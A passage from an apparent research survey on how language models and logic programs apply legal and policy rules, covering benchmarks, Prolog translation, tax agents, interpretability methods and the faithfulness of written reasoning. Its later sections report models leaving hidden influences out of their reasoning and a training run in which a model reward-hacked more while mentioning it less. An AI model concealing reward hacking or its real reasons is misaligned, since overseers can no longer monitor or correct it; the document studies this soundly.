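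GPT-4o's average score hid a pattern like the one in Bench-Capon's networks. The published scores imply that it was right on about 92 per cent of the puzzles whose answer was "yes", but only about half of those whose answer was "no". It was almost perfect on puzzles with two witnesses but did badly on every longer chain with an even number of witnesses. In these cases it tended to believe the first witness on the grounds that nobody had supplied evidence for the accusation. The stated rule doesn't require such evidence, so the model had added a condition.

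In a harder version, several people can accuse the same witness. Suppose Bob and Charlie both say Alice is lying, and Dan says Charlie is lying. Bob's accusation still stands, so the model should not believe Alice. GPT-4o went through the statements in order, from Alice's to Dan's, but left Bob's out of its conclusion and wrongly answered "yes". The order of the statements makes no difference under the rule, yet GPT-4o answered correctly when Steging and colleagues gave it the same four statements in a different order, beginning with Dan's.

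OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved all 75 simple chains it received. It sometimes noticed that the answer depended on whether the number of witnesses was odd. This shortcut works for a single chain but fails when there are several accusers, so a perfect score on the chains doesn't show that a model would apply the rule elsewhere. Steging and colleagues then gave o1-preview 262 of the harder puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, and it answered 91.6 per cent correctly.

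The published scores imply that only 12 of these 262 puzzles had the answer "yes". A program that always answered "no" would have scored 95.4 per cent without reading the testimony, but it would have missed all 12 "yes" puzzles, which o1-preview answered correctly.

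## How reliably do language models apply stated rules, compared with logic programs?

The witness puzzles gave the models one short rule to apply repeatedly. The rules in statutes and company policies are longer, and a model can make errors of interpretation, by misreading the rule or the facts, or errors of inference, by reading both correctly but drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. A logic program rules out errors of inference because a fixed procedure derives every conclusion from the written rules, but a person or a model has to write the program first.

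### From "must" to "may"

Ozeki and colleagues tested inference with 640 problems about norms, which required very little interpretation. Each problem gives a premise, such as "You are not required to attend the meeting", and asks whether a conclusion follows, such as "You are permitted not to attend the meeting". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 84 per cent right when the prompt contained only the problem. Adding one solved example of each of the 11 inference patterns raised its score to 97 per cent, but adding an instruction to think step by step instead raised it only to 85 per cent.

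The examples may have helped mainly by showing how the researchers would mark the answers. Three of the patterns involve the word "or", and on these the answer key differs from standard deontic logic. In that logic, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", because anyone who posts the letter has either posted it or burned it. Most people find this consequence, known as Ross's paradox, absurd, and Ozeki and colleagues mark the inference as invalid. They mark as valid the step from "you may travel to Japan or France" to "you may travel to Japan", which standard deontic logic doesn't allow. Both decisions are sensible, but a prompt without examples doesn't show which standard applies. The published scores imply that GPT-4o made 101 mistakes without examples, 56 of them on these three patterns, and that it made none on these patterns with examples.

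The scoring of permission is also doubtful. GPT-4o made only 19 mistakes with examples, and 11 of these were refusals to infer a permission from an obligation. Ozeki and colleagues express permission in five ways, including "you can choose to". When GPT-4o explained its reasoning, it rejected the step from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health", because a choice implies an option. Most English speakers would probably agree. "You can choose to" suggests that an act is optional, and in the deontic square no obligatory act is optional. If the five phrases are equally common, this one appears in about 12 of the 60 problems of this pattern, so it could account for all 11 mistakes.

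Without examples, GPT-4o got 26 of the same 60 problems wrong but always accepted the step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", which is the same inference in reverse and valid for the same reason. Even if the doubtful phrase explains 12 of the mistakes, the other 14 are real inconsistencies.

GPT-4o also reasoned less well about norms that contradict common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Without examples, it got 94 per cent of the common-sense problems right, 87 per cent of those with made-up words and 72 per cent of those that contradicted common sense. Part of this gap comes from the test design, because the letter-burning pattern, on which GPT-4o did badly, had no common-sense version. Without that pattern, the lowest figure rises from 72 to 77 per cent, still well below 94. The weakness matters because institutions have odd rules. Bench-Capon's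 invented benefit paid out-patients' visitors only if they lived far away, and a model biased towards what seems reasonable might apply such a rule backwards.

In another part of the test, the model received two premises, such as that all first-year students must submit a paper and that Bob is not a first-year student. These premises don't imply that Bob is free not to submit one, because some other rule may require it. GPT-4o had particular trouble with this pattern. But a logic program that contained only the rule about first-year students would also conclude that Bob need not submit a paper, since such programs usually treat whatever they cannot prove as false. That conclusion is justified only if the list of rules is complete.

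### Translating a policy into Prolog

Most of the researchers who combine language models with logic programs use Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules. The library's leaving rule, with its exemption for staff, takes one line:

`must_leave(X) :- rings(X), \+ staff(X).`

This means that X must leave if X's phone rings and X is not known to be staff. If somebody adds the fact `rings(anna)` and asks whether Anna must leave, Prolog works backwards from the question. It searches for proof that her phone is ringing and finds it, then searches for proof that she is staff and finds none, so it returns yes.

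To use Prolog on a real case, a language model translates the rules, facts and question into a program, which the Prolog software runs to produce the answer. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Linda, who is flying business class from Charlotte to Phoenix on a $186 ticket and has four bags to check. Two are free, the third costs $150 and the fourth $200. A bag that is too large or too heavy also incurs a surcharge, but a bag that is both incurs only the larger surcharge. Free bags have a higher weight limit than paid ones.

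| Bag | Length + width + height | Weight | Surcharge as a free bag | Surcharge as a paid bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 in | 95 lb | $200 | $200 |
| B | 80 in | 74 lb | $200 | $200 |
| C | 63 in | 54 lb | $30 | $100 |
| D | 88 in | 52 lb | $200 | $200 |

Only bag C's surcharge depends on whether the bag is free. The program tries every pair of free bags and keeps the cheapest result, so C is one of the free bags. The total is $1,166: $186 for the ticket, $350 for the two paid bags and $630 in surcharges.

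Suppose the model had instead written a program that treats the first two bags on the list as free. The program would then charge for bag C, and the total would be $1,236. It would run normally and every step of its derivation would be valid, but the total would be $70 too high, only because the model misread the policy.

### Hard cases from four areas of law and policy

DeonticBench, which Dou and colleagues published in April 2026, contains 6,232 tasks of this sort, covering US federal tax, airline baggage, state housing law and immigration appeals. Housing accounts for 5,314 of them, so an average over the whole set would mostly reflect performance on housing law. Each task includes the relevant rules, so a model does not have to know the law in advance.

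Dou and colleagues report results only for small "hard" subsets of 28 to 80 tasks. To select these, they had three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5) each write two Prolog programs for every task. A task became a candidate if at least one program failed. People then removed the ambiguous tasks, and the researchers kept some of the rest.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 35 hard tax calculations, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. For the last column, the prompt included examples of correct programs for other cases.

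| Model | Answering directly | Writing Prolog | Writing Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5 (20–49) | 44.4 (29–60) | 15.2 (3–29) |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 (6–29) | 44.0 (29–60) | 33.1 (17–49) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 (9–34) | 27.6 (14–43) | 17.1 (6–29) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 (26–57) | 21.9 (9–37) | 21.6 (9–34) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 (17–46) | 0.9 (0–6) | 2.7 (0–9) |

Prolog seems to have helped o3 and harmed Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the intervals are so wide that either difference could be partly due to chance. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.1, which did much better with Prolog, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could hardly write a working program.

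The selection of tasks also biases the comparison against Prolog. If problems are chosen because a model's Prolog programs failed on them, the same model will probably do badly when it writes Prolog for them again. The problems were not chosen for being hard to answer directly. Claude's drop from 41 to 22 per cent is therefore weak evidence that it should answer tax questions without a program. The improvement for o3 is more impressive than it looks, since the tasks were chosen partly because o3 had failed on them.

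Writing Prolog improved the baggage results only when the models were given examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 6 per cent of the hard baggage cases right whether it answered directly or wrote Prolog without examples, but 86 per cent when it wrote Prolog with them. o3 got 38 per cent right answering directly, 19 per cent writing Prolog without examples and 91 per cent with them. All these cases use the same airline's policy, so a correct program for one passenger contains most of the fee rules needed for the next, and the model can copy them and change the facts. This probably explains why examples helped less with tax, where different cases depend on different sections of the statute.

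The housing results suggest a problem with the questions. On the hard subset, all eight general-purpose models scored between 17 and 32 out of 100 when they answered yes or no directly, whereas random guessing would score near 50. (The measure, macro-F1, averages a model's performance on the "yes" and "no" cases.) To score so far below chance, the models must be reading the statutes in a way that regularly leads to the opposite of the official answer. They may all be making the same mistake, but some of the official answers may also be doubtful. One of the benchmark's published examples asks whether Michigan eviction cases are first heard in municipal court. The official answer is yes, but a lawyer could reasonably answer no, because the statute describes municipal courts as the proper place to start such cases only in districts where the district court is not operating.

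### What a wrong answer costs

A model that answers directly almost always gives some answer, whereas a Prolog program may crash, run forever or print unusable output. Dou and colleagues found that models writing Prolog more often failed to answer, while models answering directly gave more wrong answers. DeonticBench counts both as failures, but they are very different for a taxpayer, who can still go to an accountant after getting no answer.

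Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, put a price on each outcome. They used the 100 tax calculations in a dataset called SARA, which also supplied the tax tasks in DeonticBench. SARA consists of nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguities, and 376 invented cases. People have translated all of it into Prolog by hand. The researchers charged each system as follows:

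- If it overstates the tax, the cost is the whole excess.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10 per cent of the amount due, whichever is larger, the cost is 20 per cent of the shortfall, which is the legal penalty.
- If it gives no answer, the cost is $270, the average American's cost of filing a tax return.
- A correct answer or a smaller understatement costs nothing.

The table shows the results for 100 cases. In the last two rows, the model translated only the facts of each case, using five similar cases that people had already translated. Prolog then combined these facts with the hand-written version of the statutes.

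| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, answering directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, writing the whole program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, answering directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, writing the whole program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-4.1, with hand-written statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-5, with hand-written statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

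GPT-5 gave far fewer right answers when it wrote the whole program, but its average cost fell by more than half because it also gave fewer wrong answers. This difference is uncertain because the margin of error on the $299 is almost as large as the figure itself. A few very large mistakes can dominate the average. With the hand-written statutes, GPT-4.1 was right slightly more often than GPT-5, but its average cost was about 15 times as high.

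A program's failure to run reveals only some of the model's errors. Prolog stops at a missing bracket or an undefined term, but it still runs if the model has entered the wrong filing status. When GPT-5 wrote the whole program and obtained an answer, it was right 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than when it answered every question directly (76 per cent). The improvement for o3 was larger, from 56 to 83 per cent.

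Jurayj and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which accepts an answer only if two separate attempts agree. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same figure directly and through the hand-written statutes, it gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones. It gave no answer in the other 53 cases, which at $270 each account for its entire average cost of $143. At these prices, the safest system was much more expensive than GPT-5, which made nine mistakes.

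The prices assigned to errors are debatable. An overstatement of $5,000 costs $5,000, as though the taxpayer could never get the money back, while an understatement of $5,000 costs nothing. A system that tends to guess low therefore looks better than it should. The figures show that a more accurate system can also cost more, but a company couldn't use them to work out what it would have to charge.

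### When the tax law changes

The hand-written statutes helped most models a great deal, and in *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the statutes also made the results more stable. The researchers suspected that SARA was in newer models' training data, so they showed each model four almost identical versions of a SARA case, including the original, and asked which matched the dataset word for word. After correcting for guessing and for bias towards certain answer positions, they estimated that Gemini 3 Pro recognised at least 90 per cent of the originals and GPT-4o about 25 per cent.

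They then changed the numbers in the statutes, in the cases, or in both. Answering directly, GPT-5 judged 98 per cent of claims about amounts correctly in the original dataset, but 73 per cent when both sets of numbers were changed. When it translated the facts and left the rest to Prolog, it scored 95 per cent on both versions. Memorisation probably explains some of the drop, and GPT-4o, which seemed to have memorised little of the dataset, showed no drop. But in the versions with new case figures, the false claims were only 1 to 5 per cent away from the true amount, so judging them may also have required more careful arithmetic.

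The changes did less harm when the task was to calculate the tax rather than to judge a claim. GPT-5's score fell from 80 to 74 per cent when it answered directly, but rose from 83 to 89 per cent when it used Prolog. However, o4-mini's score with Prolog fell from 85 to 70 per cent.

The experiment gives Prolog an important advantage because Kordjamshidi and colleagues obtained the right answers to the new cases by running the same hand-written statutes that the Prolog route uses. The Prolog route therefore starts with the answer key's interpretation of the law, which a model reading the English text has to work out. This advantage is smaller than it would be with real legislation because SARA was edited to remove ambiguities. Even so, the results show the value of having a correct formal statute, not that a model can write one.

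Even with this advantage, Prolog did worse than direct answering on questions that needed no arithmetic, such as whether somebody counts as a dependant. GPT-5 got 90 per cent of these right when it answered directly and 81 per cent when it used Prolog. Such questions need little reasoning, so a solver can prevent few errors of inference, and the model may misstate a fact each time it translates a case into Prolog.

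### Letting the model search the rules

Letting models look up the rules might help if they fail because they overlook the relevant provision. In the experiments above, the model received all the rules in one prompt. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, instead put the rules in a file and let the model search it with ordinary computer commands, read selected parts and run calculations in Python. The software that relays the commands is called a harness.

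On DeonticBench's hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30 to 60 per cent with a harness called Terminus-KIRA, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36 to 54. Among open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B's score fell from 34 to 11 per cent, but the larger Qwen3.5-397B's rose from 53 to 77, the best result with this harness. These results don't fully support Dou and colleagues' conclusion that a harness helps frontier models but makes open-source models worse.

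They suggest that the extra steps lead weaker models to give longer and more confident wrong answers. Some of the harm came from the ten-minute limit on each attempt. With Terminus-KIRA, the open models ran out of time in about a quarter of their attempts, which counted as wrong answers. Qwen3.5-35B scored 37 per cent with a different harness, Claude Code, slightly better than it did without any tools.

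The gains for the frontier models may not come from searching alone, since the harness also let them do arithmetic in Python and check their work. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, so the tools may have partly replaced reasoning they would otherwise have done.

The two studies also report different results for models without tools. When GPT-5.1 answered the hard tax questions directly, it scored 16 per cent in the first study and 54 per cent in the second. The prompts or settings must have differed, and they changed this model's score more than either Prolog or the harness did. Comparing methods within one study is therefore more informative than taking a single score from it.

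### Newer models on tax returns

Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones in these comparisons. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested the frontier models of the time on complete US tax returns, and the best got fewer than a third right. The models misused tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

A more recent test by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, is harder in one respect, because the model has to notice what information is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for it. The taxpayer answers only the exact question asked. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked entry right in 64.0 per cent of cases, the highest of nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome most often, in 81.8 per cent. At least 17.8 per cent of Fable's returns therefore had the right outcome but a mistake in the entries, since no model got more than 64.0 per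 cent fully correct.

Vals AI's *tax agent bench* scores different tax skills separately. Calculation is the easiest category. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 88 per cent, the top five models all scored above 83 per cent, and the weakest model scored 55 per cent. At finding the right rule or source, GLM 5.3 had the best score, 81 per cent, but GPT-5.5 scored only 44 per cent. On Vals AI's separate set of tax questions, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the best score on 1 September 2026, 80 per cent.

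Models have therefore become much better at applying tax rules without a solver, though they still make too many mistakes to file returns unchecked. These tests don't measure how much a logic program would improve the results. If models improve faster at calculation than at finding and reading the rules, solvers will become less useful, since they mainly help with calculation.

### Where the errors arise

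Dou and colleagues examined the DeonticBench cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got wrong on every attempt, and compared the models' programs with correct ones. The table shows the percentage of failures due to each cause when the models wrote Prolog without examples.

| Area | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong calculation | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | 35 | 52 | 13 | – |
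| Tax claims, true or false | 47 | 42 | 12 | – |
| Baggage fees | 12 | 6 | 75 | 7 |
| Housing law | 93.5 | – | – | 6.5 |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3 | – | – | 22.7 |

All of these mistakes come from the model, not from Prolog's deductions. Even the calculations are wrong only because the model gave Prolog the wrong formula or threshold. Choosing the wrong free bags for Linda would belong in this column.

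Models often record the wrong facts in tax cases because a few ordinary details can decide which rules apply. In one case, Alice's husband died in February 2016, and she continues to keep a home for their teenage son. To calculate her tax for 2017, the model has to recognise her as a surviving spouse, which entitles her to the same tax bands as a married couple filing together. She also paid six farm workers $5,012 each, so she owes a separate employer's tax of 6 per cent, or about $1,804 in total. If the model records her as single or overlooks the workers, Prolog will calculate precisely from those errors and produce the wrong amount.

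Models also have trouble with exceptions. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tested models on 2,290 legal provisions in several languages and found that exceptions inside other exceptions were much harder for them than simple rules, even when the texts were equally long. The models were good at finding the relevant words but worse at working out which part of the rule each exception modified. For example, if a library bans food except for staff, unless they are near the rare books, a model can find all three phrases and still conclude that visitors may eat away from the rare books.

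A program can also give the right answer despite containing a wrong rule. DeonticBench includes a reference program for every task. The researchers kept a program only if it ran and its answer matched the official one, and people checked a sample in more detail. One published program concerns someone who posted a bond promising to produce a foreign national when the immigration authorities asked, but did not. His defence was that the notice for the original hearing lacked a time and place. The program correctly dismisses his appeal. But its rules treat the breach as "substantial" only if the person has raised this unsuccessful defence, so someone who broke the same promise and said nothing would have committed no substantial breach. The appeal would still fail on another condition, so comparing the answers did not reveal the mistake.

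Anyone who reads that program can find the faulty rule and correct it once for every later case that uses the program. When the model answers directly, there is no program to correct. The model may write out its reasoning, but that text may not be what produced the answer.

*Law And Order* (2026) automates the repair. Current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, translate tax forms and their instructions into a program. The system runs the program on test cases, and when one fails, it uses the details of the failure to find and rewrite the faulty part. The test cases come from OpenTaxSolver, tax software whose 2025 version has about 16,000 lines of code. This is a practical way to remove misreadings, but it requires a source of right answers, and most rules have no existing software that supplies them.

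Even a good translation of the law into a program leaves some interpretation to do, because legal terms have the open texture that Hart described. Under US immigration law, for example, whether a bond breach is substantial depends partly on whether the person acted in good faith. A program can include a condition called `good_faith`, but the language model still has to determine from the case description whether it is met.

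## Can anyone see which norm a neural system applied?

If a language model decides whether somebody acted in good faith, that person may want to know what the model relied on. The word "transparency" covers three ways to find out. People can read the system's rules, if it has readable ones. Analysts can compute an explanation after the decision by varying the inputs or examining the network's activations. People can also ask the system for its reasons, which language models give in fluent English. These methods may give different answers. A model that controlled the library's door camera might cite the exemption for staff when asked why it let people stay, while an analysis of its inputs showed that it had relied on their lanyards.

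### Measuring which facts mattered

Steging and colleagues tried two widely used explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, on the networks that learned to award Bench-Capon's hospital benefit while ignoring some of its conditions. These networks are a good test of such methods because anyone who knows all six conditions can tell whether an explanation exposes the fault.

LIME takes one case, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the network's output for cases close to the original. If a fact has a large weight, changing it would change the output. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In effect, it reveals the facts of a case one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the network's output over the possible values of the facts still hidden. Each fact's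 credit is the average change in output when it is revealed.

The researchers applied SHAP to 500 ordinary test cases. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, most of the 12 relevant facts had more effect than the 52 random numbers. But the claimant's sex and the type of patient were not among the 20 most influential inputs, and distance had about as much effect as the random numbers. Someone who knew the conditions could see from this chart that the network had not learned all of them.

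The network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases looked much better, because patient type and distance now had large effects, as they should. Yet it scored only 64 per cent on the test of the distance condition, so it was using the right facts in the wrong way. LIME results for ten cases per combination of network and training set did not contradict SHAP. The researchers concluded that neither high accuracy nor an acceptable explanation guarantees a sound rationale.

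A small calculation shows how SHAP can miss such a fault. Suppose a network uses only patient type and distance, and the four combinations are equally common. Under the correct rule, it outputs 1 (approve) for visitors who live near an in-patient or far from an out-patient, and 0 for the rest. For a visitor who lives near an in-patient, SHAP starts from the average output, 0.5. Adding "in-patient" leaves the average at 0.5, because half of in-patients' visitors live near and half live far away. Adding "near" then raises it to 1. In the other order, "near" adds nothing and "in-patient" adds 0.5, so each fact gets an average credit of 0.25.

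For a network that has learned the exact opposite rule, each fact gets −0.25. A chart that ranks facts by the average size of their effects, ignoring the sign, would be identical for the two networks, although they give opposite answers for every visitor. Bench-Capon had a similar problem in 1993 when he ran his networks backwards, from an approval to the inputs that would produce it. That method can't describe a fact that counts in favour of one claimant and against another.

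A reader also needs to know the norm to interpret the chart. Sex had a fairly small effect even in a network with a much sounder rationale, because it matters only for men aged between 60 and 65. The chart doesn't show that a small effect was correct for sex but a fault for distance.

### A moral direction in BERT

A language model has no input labelled "distance" or "sex", so many researchers look for concepts in its activations instead. Guarini had found that the direction of greatest variation in his small network separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for something similar in BERT, which nobody had trained to judge actions. Their method has five steps:

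1. Choose verbs for actions that people regard as good, neutral or bad, such as "help", "love", "lie" and "steal".
2. Put each verb into several question templates, such as "Should I lie?"
3. Convert each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the sentence, and average the embeddings for each verb.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the direction **m** along which the verbs differ most.
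5. Score any new phrase by how far its embedding **u** lies along that direction: score = **u** · **m**.

The researchers then rescaled the scores so that "killing people" got −1. To compare these scores with human opinion, they asked 29 students and 234 online participants yes-or-no questions about the same acts and converted the share of "yes" answers to the same scale.

| Act | BERT's score | Students | Online participants |
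|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The correlation was 0.78 with the students and 0.79 with the online participants, so the direction accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in human answers. The direction separates killing time from killing people, so it does more than sort verbs into good and bad. It also picked the more acceptable of two statements in 84 per cent of 966 pairs, many of which differed by only a few words or an added justification.

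However, the direction accounted for only about a quarter of the variation among the chosen verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues started from random sets of verbs, the resulting directions correlated at most moderately with human opinion. So morality is not the main way BERT distinguishes actions in general. The researchers found a moral direction because they chose verbs that differ morally. They also took those verbs and the basic acts in their surveys from the same earlier study, and many of the acts were extreme, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

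They used the direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. A program scored each possible continuation of a text with BERT and removed those that scored too low. The share of prompts that produced at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.8 to 1.2 per cent. The direction is therefore useful for scoring text, but the program applied it, and the result doesn't show whether BERT or GPT-2 relies on any such direction in its own predictions.

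### Does the model use what researchers find?

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains the general problem. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene, for example by copying an activation from one run into another and checking whether the output changes.

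Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, combined both kinds of evidence in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction in a model's activations for each concern, they averaged its activations on about 200 short scenarios involving that concern and subtracted the average on contrasting scenarios.

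Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In the seven models that had only learned to predict text, all five directions separated the relevant posts from a baseline. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others but did not create them. Some of the separations were slight, even though they measured each direction at the layer where it worked best. In the weakest case, a relevant post may have scored higher than a baseline post in little more than 55 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50.

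Yu and colleagues added a multiple of each direction to the model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted almost exactly in proportion to the amount added. Adding the directions also shifted answers about personal values and political ideology. They interpret this as a sign that the model links these subjects as people do, but it also means a direction labelled "authority" affects more than judgements about authority.

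Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. Unlike a correlation, it shows that a direction can control the answers. But a large enough push might affect the output through parts of the network that the direction never reaches in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026) demonstrated this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* with a feature that other researchers had found in Google's Gemma 2 model. The feature tends to be active when a question is about a film, song, city or basketball player that the model doesn't know. Steering with it made the model decline to answer 79 per cent of such questions, up from 33 per cent.

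Che and Li then set the feature to a high value that it sometimes reaches on ordinary text. The share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. When they set the feature to a value far above any they had seen on ordinary text, the share rose by 12 points.

Their main test uses matched pairs of questions, the first about a subject the model has information about and the second about one it doesn't. Copying the feature's value from the second question into the first shows whether that value is enough to make the model decline to answer. Copying in the other direction shows whether the model still declines without it. The table gives the share of the natural difference in behaviour that each change accounted for. The first row, included for comparison, covers a set of features that a small model uses to match verbs to singular and plural subjects.

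| Feature or direction | Value copied in | Value removed |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Known or unknown, Llama 3.1 (direction) | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Known or unknown, Gemma 2 (direction) | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Unknown, Gemma 2 (the published feature) | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The published feature that strongly steered the model accounts for little of its ordinary behaviour. In Llama, the feature is nearly enough by itself to make the model decline, but removing it makes almost no difference, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. Che and Li warn that later layers can also compensate for a removal, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the feature.

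Their features are unrelated to norms, but the test would transfer easily. A researcher could take a phone ringing in a library and one ringing in a bar, swap the value of a supposed "prohibited" feature between the two cases, and measure how much of the difference in the verdict the feature accounts for. Yu and colleagues' steering results do not measure this.

Their directions distinguish moral concerns from conventional ones, because the baseline for the Reddit posts consisted of ordinary social norms, such as not using a phone in a library. People can violate either kind of norm, so the directions don't represent obligation, permission or prohibition. Anyone looking for a feature that represents obligation would have to separate the duty from the words that usually express it. A feature that became active for "you must try this cake" but not for "no phones" would be tracking vocabulary.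 *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that adding expressions of obligation, such as "must", made language models more likely to judge that a duty existed, on every morality dataset tested.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Many current models write an explanation before they answer, and it can be read without special tools. To test whether the explanation is faithful, researchers often add a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours a wrong answer. They then look at the cases where the model follows the hint and check whether its explanation mentions it.

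*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases from 12 open-weight models. These models write a long passage of reasoning, which an application may hide, before answering the user. In 55.4 per cent of the cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. A developer who read the reasoning could then have discovered an influence that was hidden from a user who saw only the answer.

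Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If a serious mistake in a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a faithfulness figure measured in one setting may not hold in another.

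*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted thoughts into a model's reasoning, such as "I should avoid Lincoln". The models then often left out an answer they had almost always given before. Describing the same thought in the instructions did not have this effect, so the reasoning does influence what follows. But the models rarely mentioned the inserted thought when explaining their answers, especially if it was blatantly improper. Qwen3-235B, which disclosed plausible thoughts more readily, disclosed the extreme ones only 17.9 per cent of the time. Because the models did not write these thoughts, the figures may not apply to reasoning they produce themselves.

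Models also reason unfaithfully when nothing has been planted to cause it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for this on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. With norms, a model might say yes both when asked whether the exemption overrides the ban and when asked whether the ban overrides the exemption. Models that reason at length were more faithful, but not completely.

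Norms may be a harder case than factual questions because several rules can often justify the same verdict. A model might send a reader out of the library because of his clothes but mention only that his phone rang. If the phone did ring, the explanation would be true, and only an experiment that changed his clothes would reveal the omission. *Lie to Me* draws a related distinction between faithfulness and "monitorability", since models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor if they leave out key factors.

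Written reasoning is still good evidence when it reveals a fault, though it is weaker evidence that there is none. In the puzzles about lying witnesses, GPT-4o's text showed it dropping Bob's accusation from its conclusion, which located the error far more precisely than its score did.

### When training penalises the reasoning

Developers can accidentally make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking also covered the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly, such as altering the tests that a program has to pass. The model could avoid the penalty either by reward hacking less or by writing less about it.

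Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the beginning of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

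If the number of hacks also grew by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the beginning there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its words would have thought it had improved, even though it was hacking more.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback of this policy is that developers have to tolerate reasoning that openly proposes to break a rule if they want to keep seeing such proposals.

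A model may be able to keep something out of its reasoning even without a penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which nobody noticed at its release because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

### What a proof trace leaves out

A logic program seems to avoid all these difficulties. If somebody asks why Anna must leave the library, Prolog can print a trace of its proof, listing the leaving rule, the fact that her phone rang and the failed search for proof that she is staff. These are the steps the program took, so the trace is a faithful explanation, which a language model's text may not be. *Lie to Me* mentions a method that uses this property by having a model translate its reasoning into symbols. The method avoids the faithfulness problem for structured tasks, but it does not extend to open-ended reasoning that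 nobody can translate.

A faithful explanation can still describe a bad decision. If Anna joined the staff this morning and nobody has updated the list, her trace will look like an ordinary reader's. The trace would also be the same if the library had abolished the rule last week, or if the programmer had forgotten the exception for the charity phone-in. A forgotten exception doesn't appear in the trace because Prolog traces only the rules that somebody wrote.

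To notice such a gap, a reader has to compare the program with the norm, and so, as with the SHAP charts, must already know the norm. A trace for the immigration appeal would have shown the faulty definition of a "substantial" breach, but only someone who knew the law would have recognised that it was wrong.

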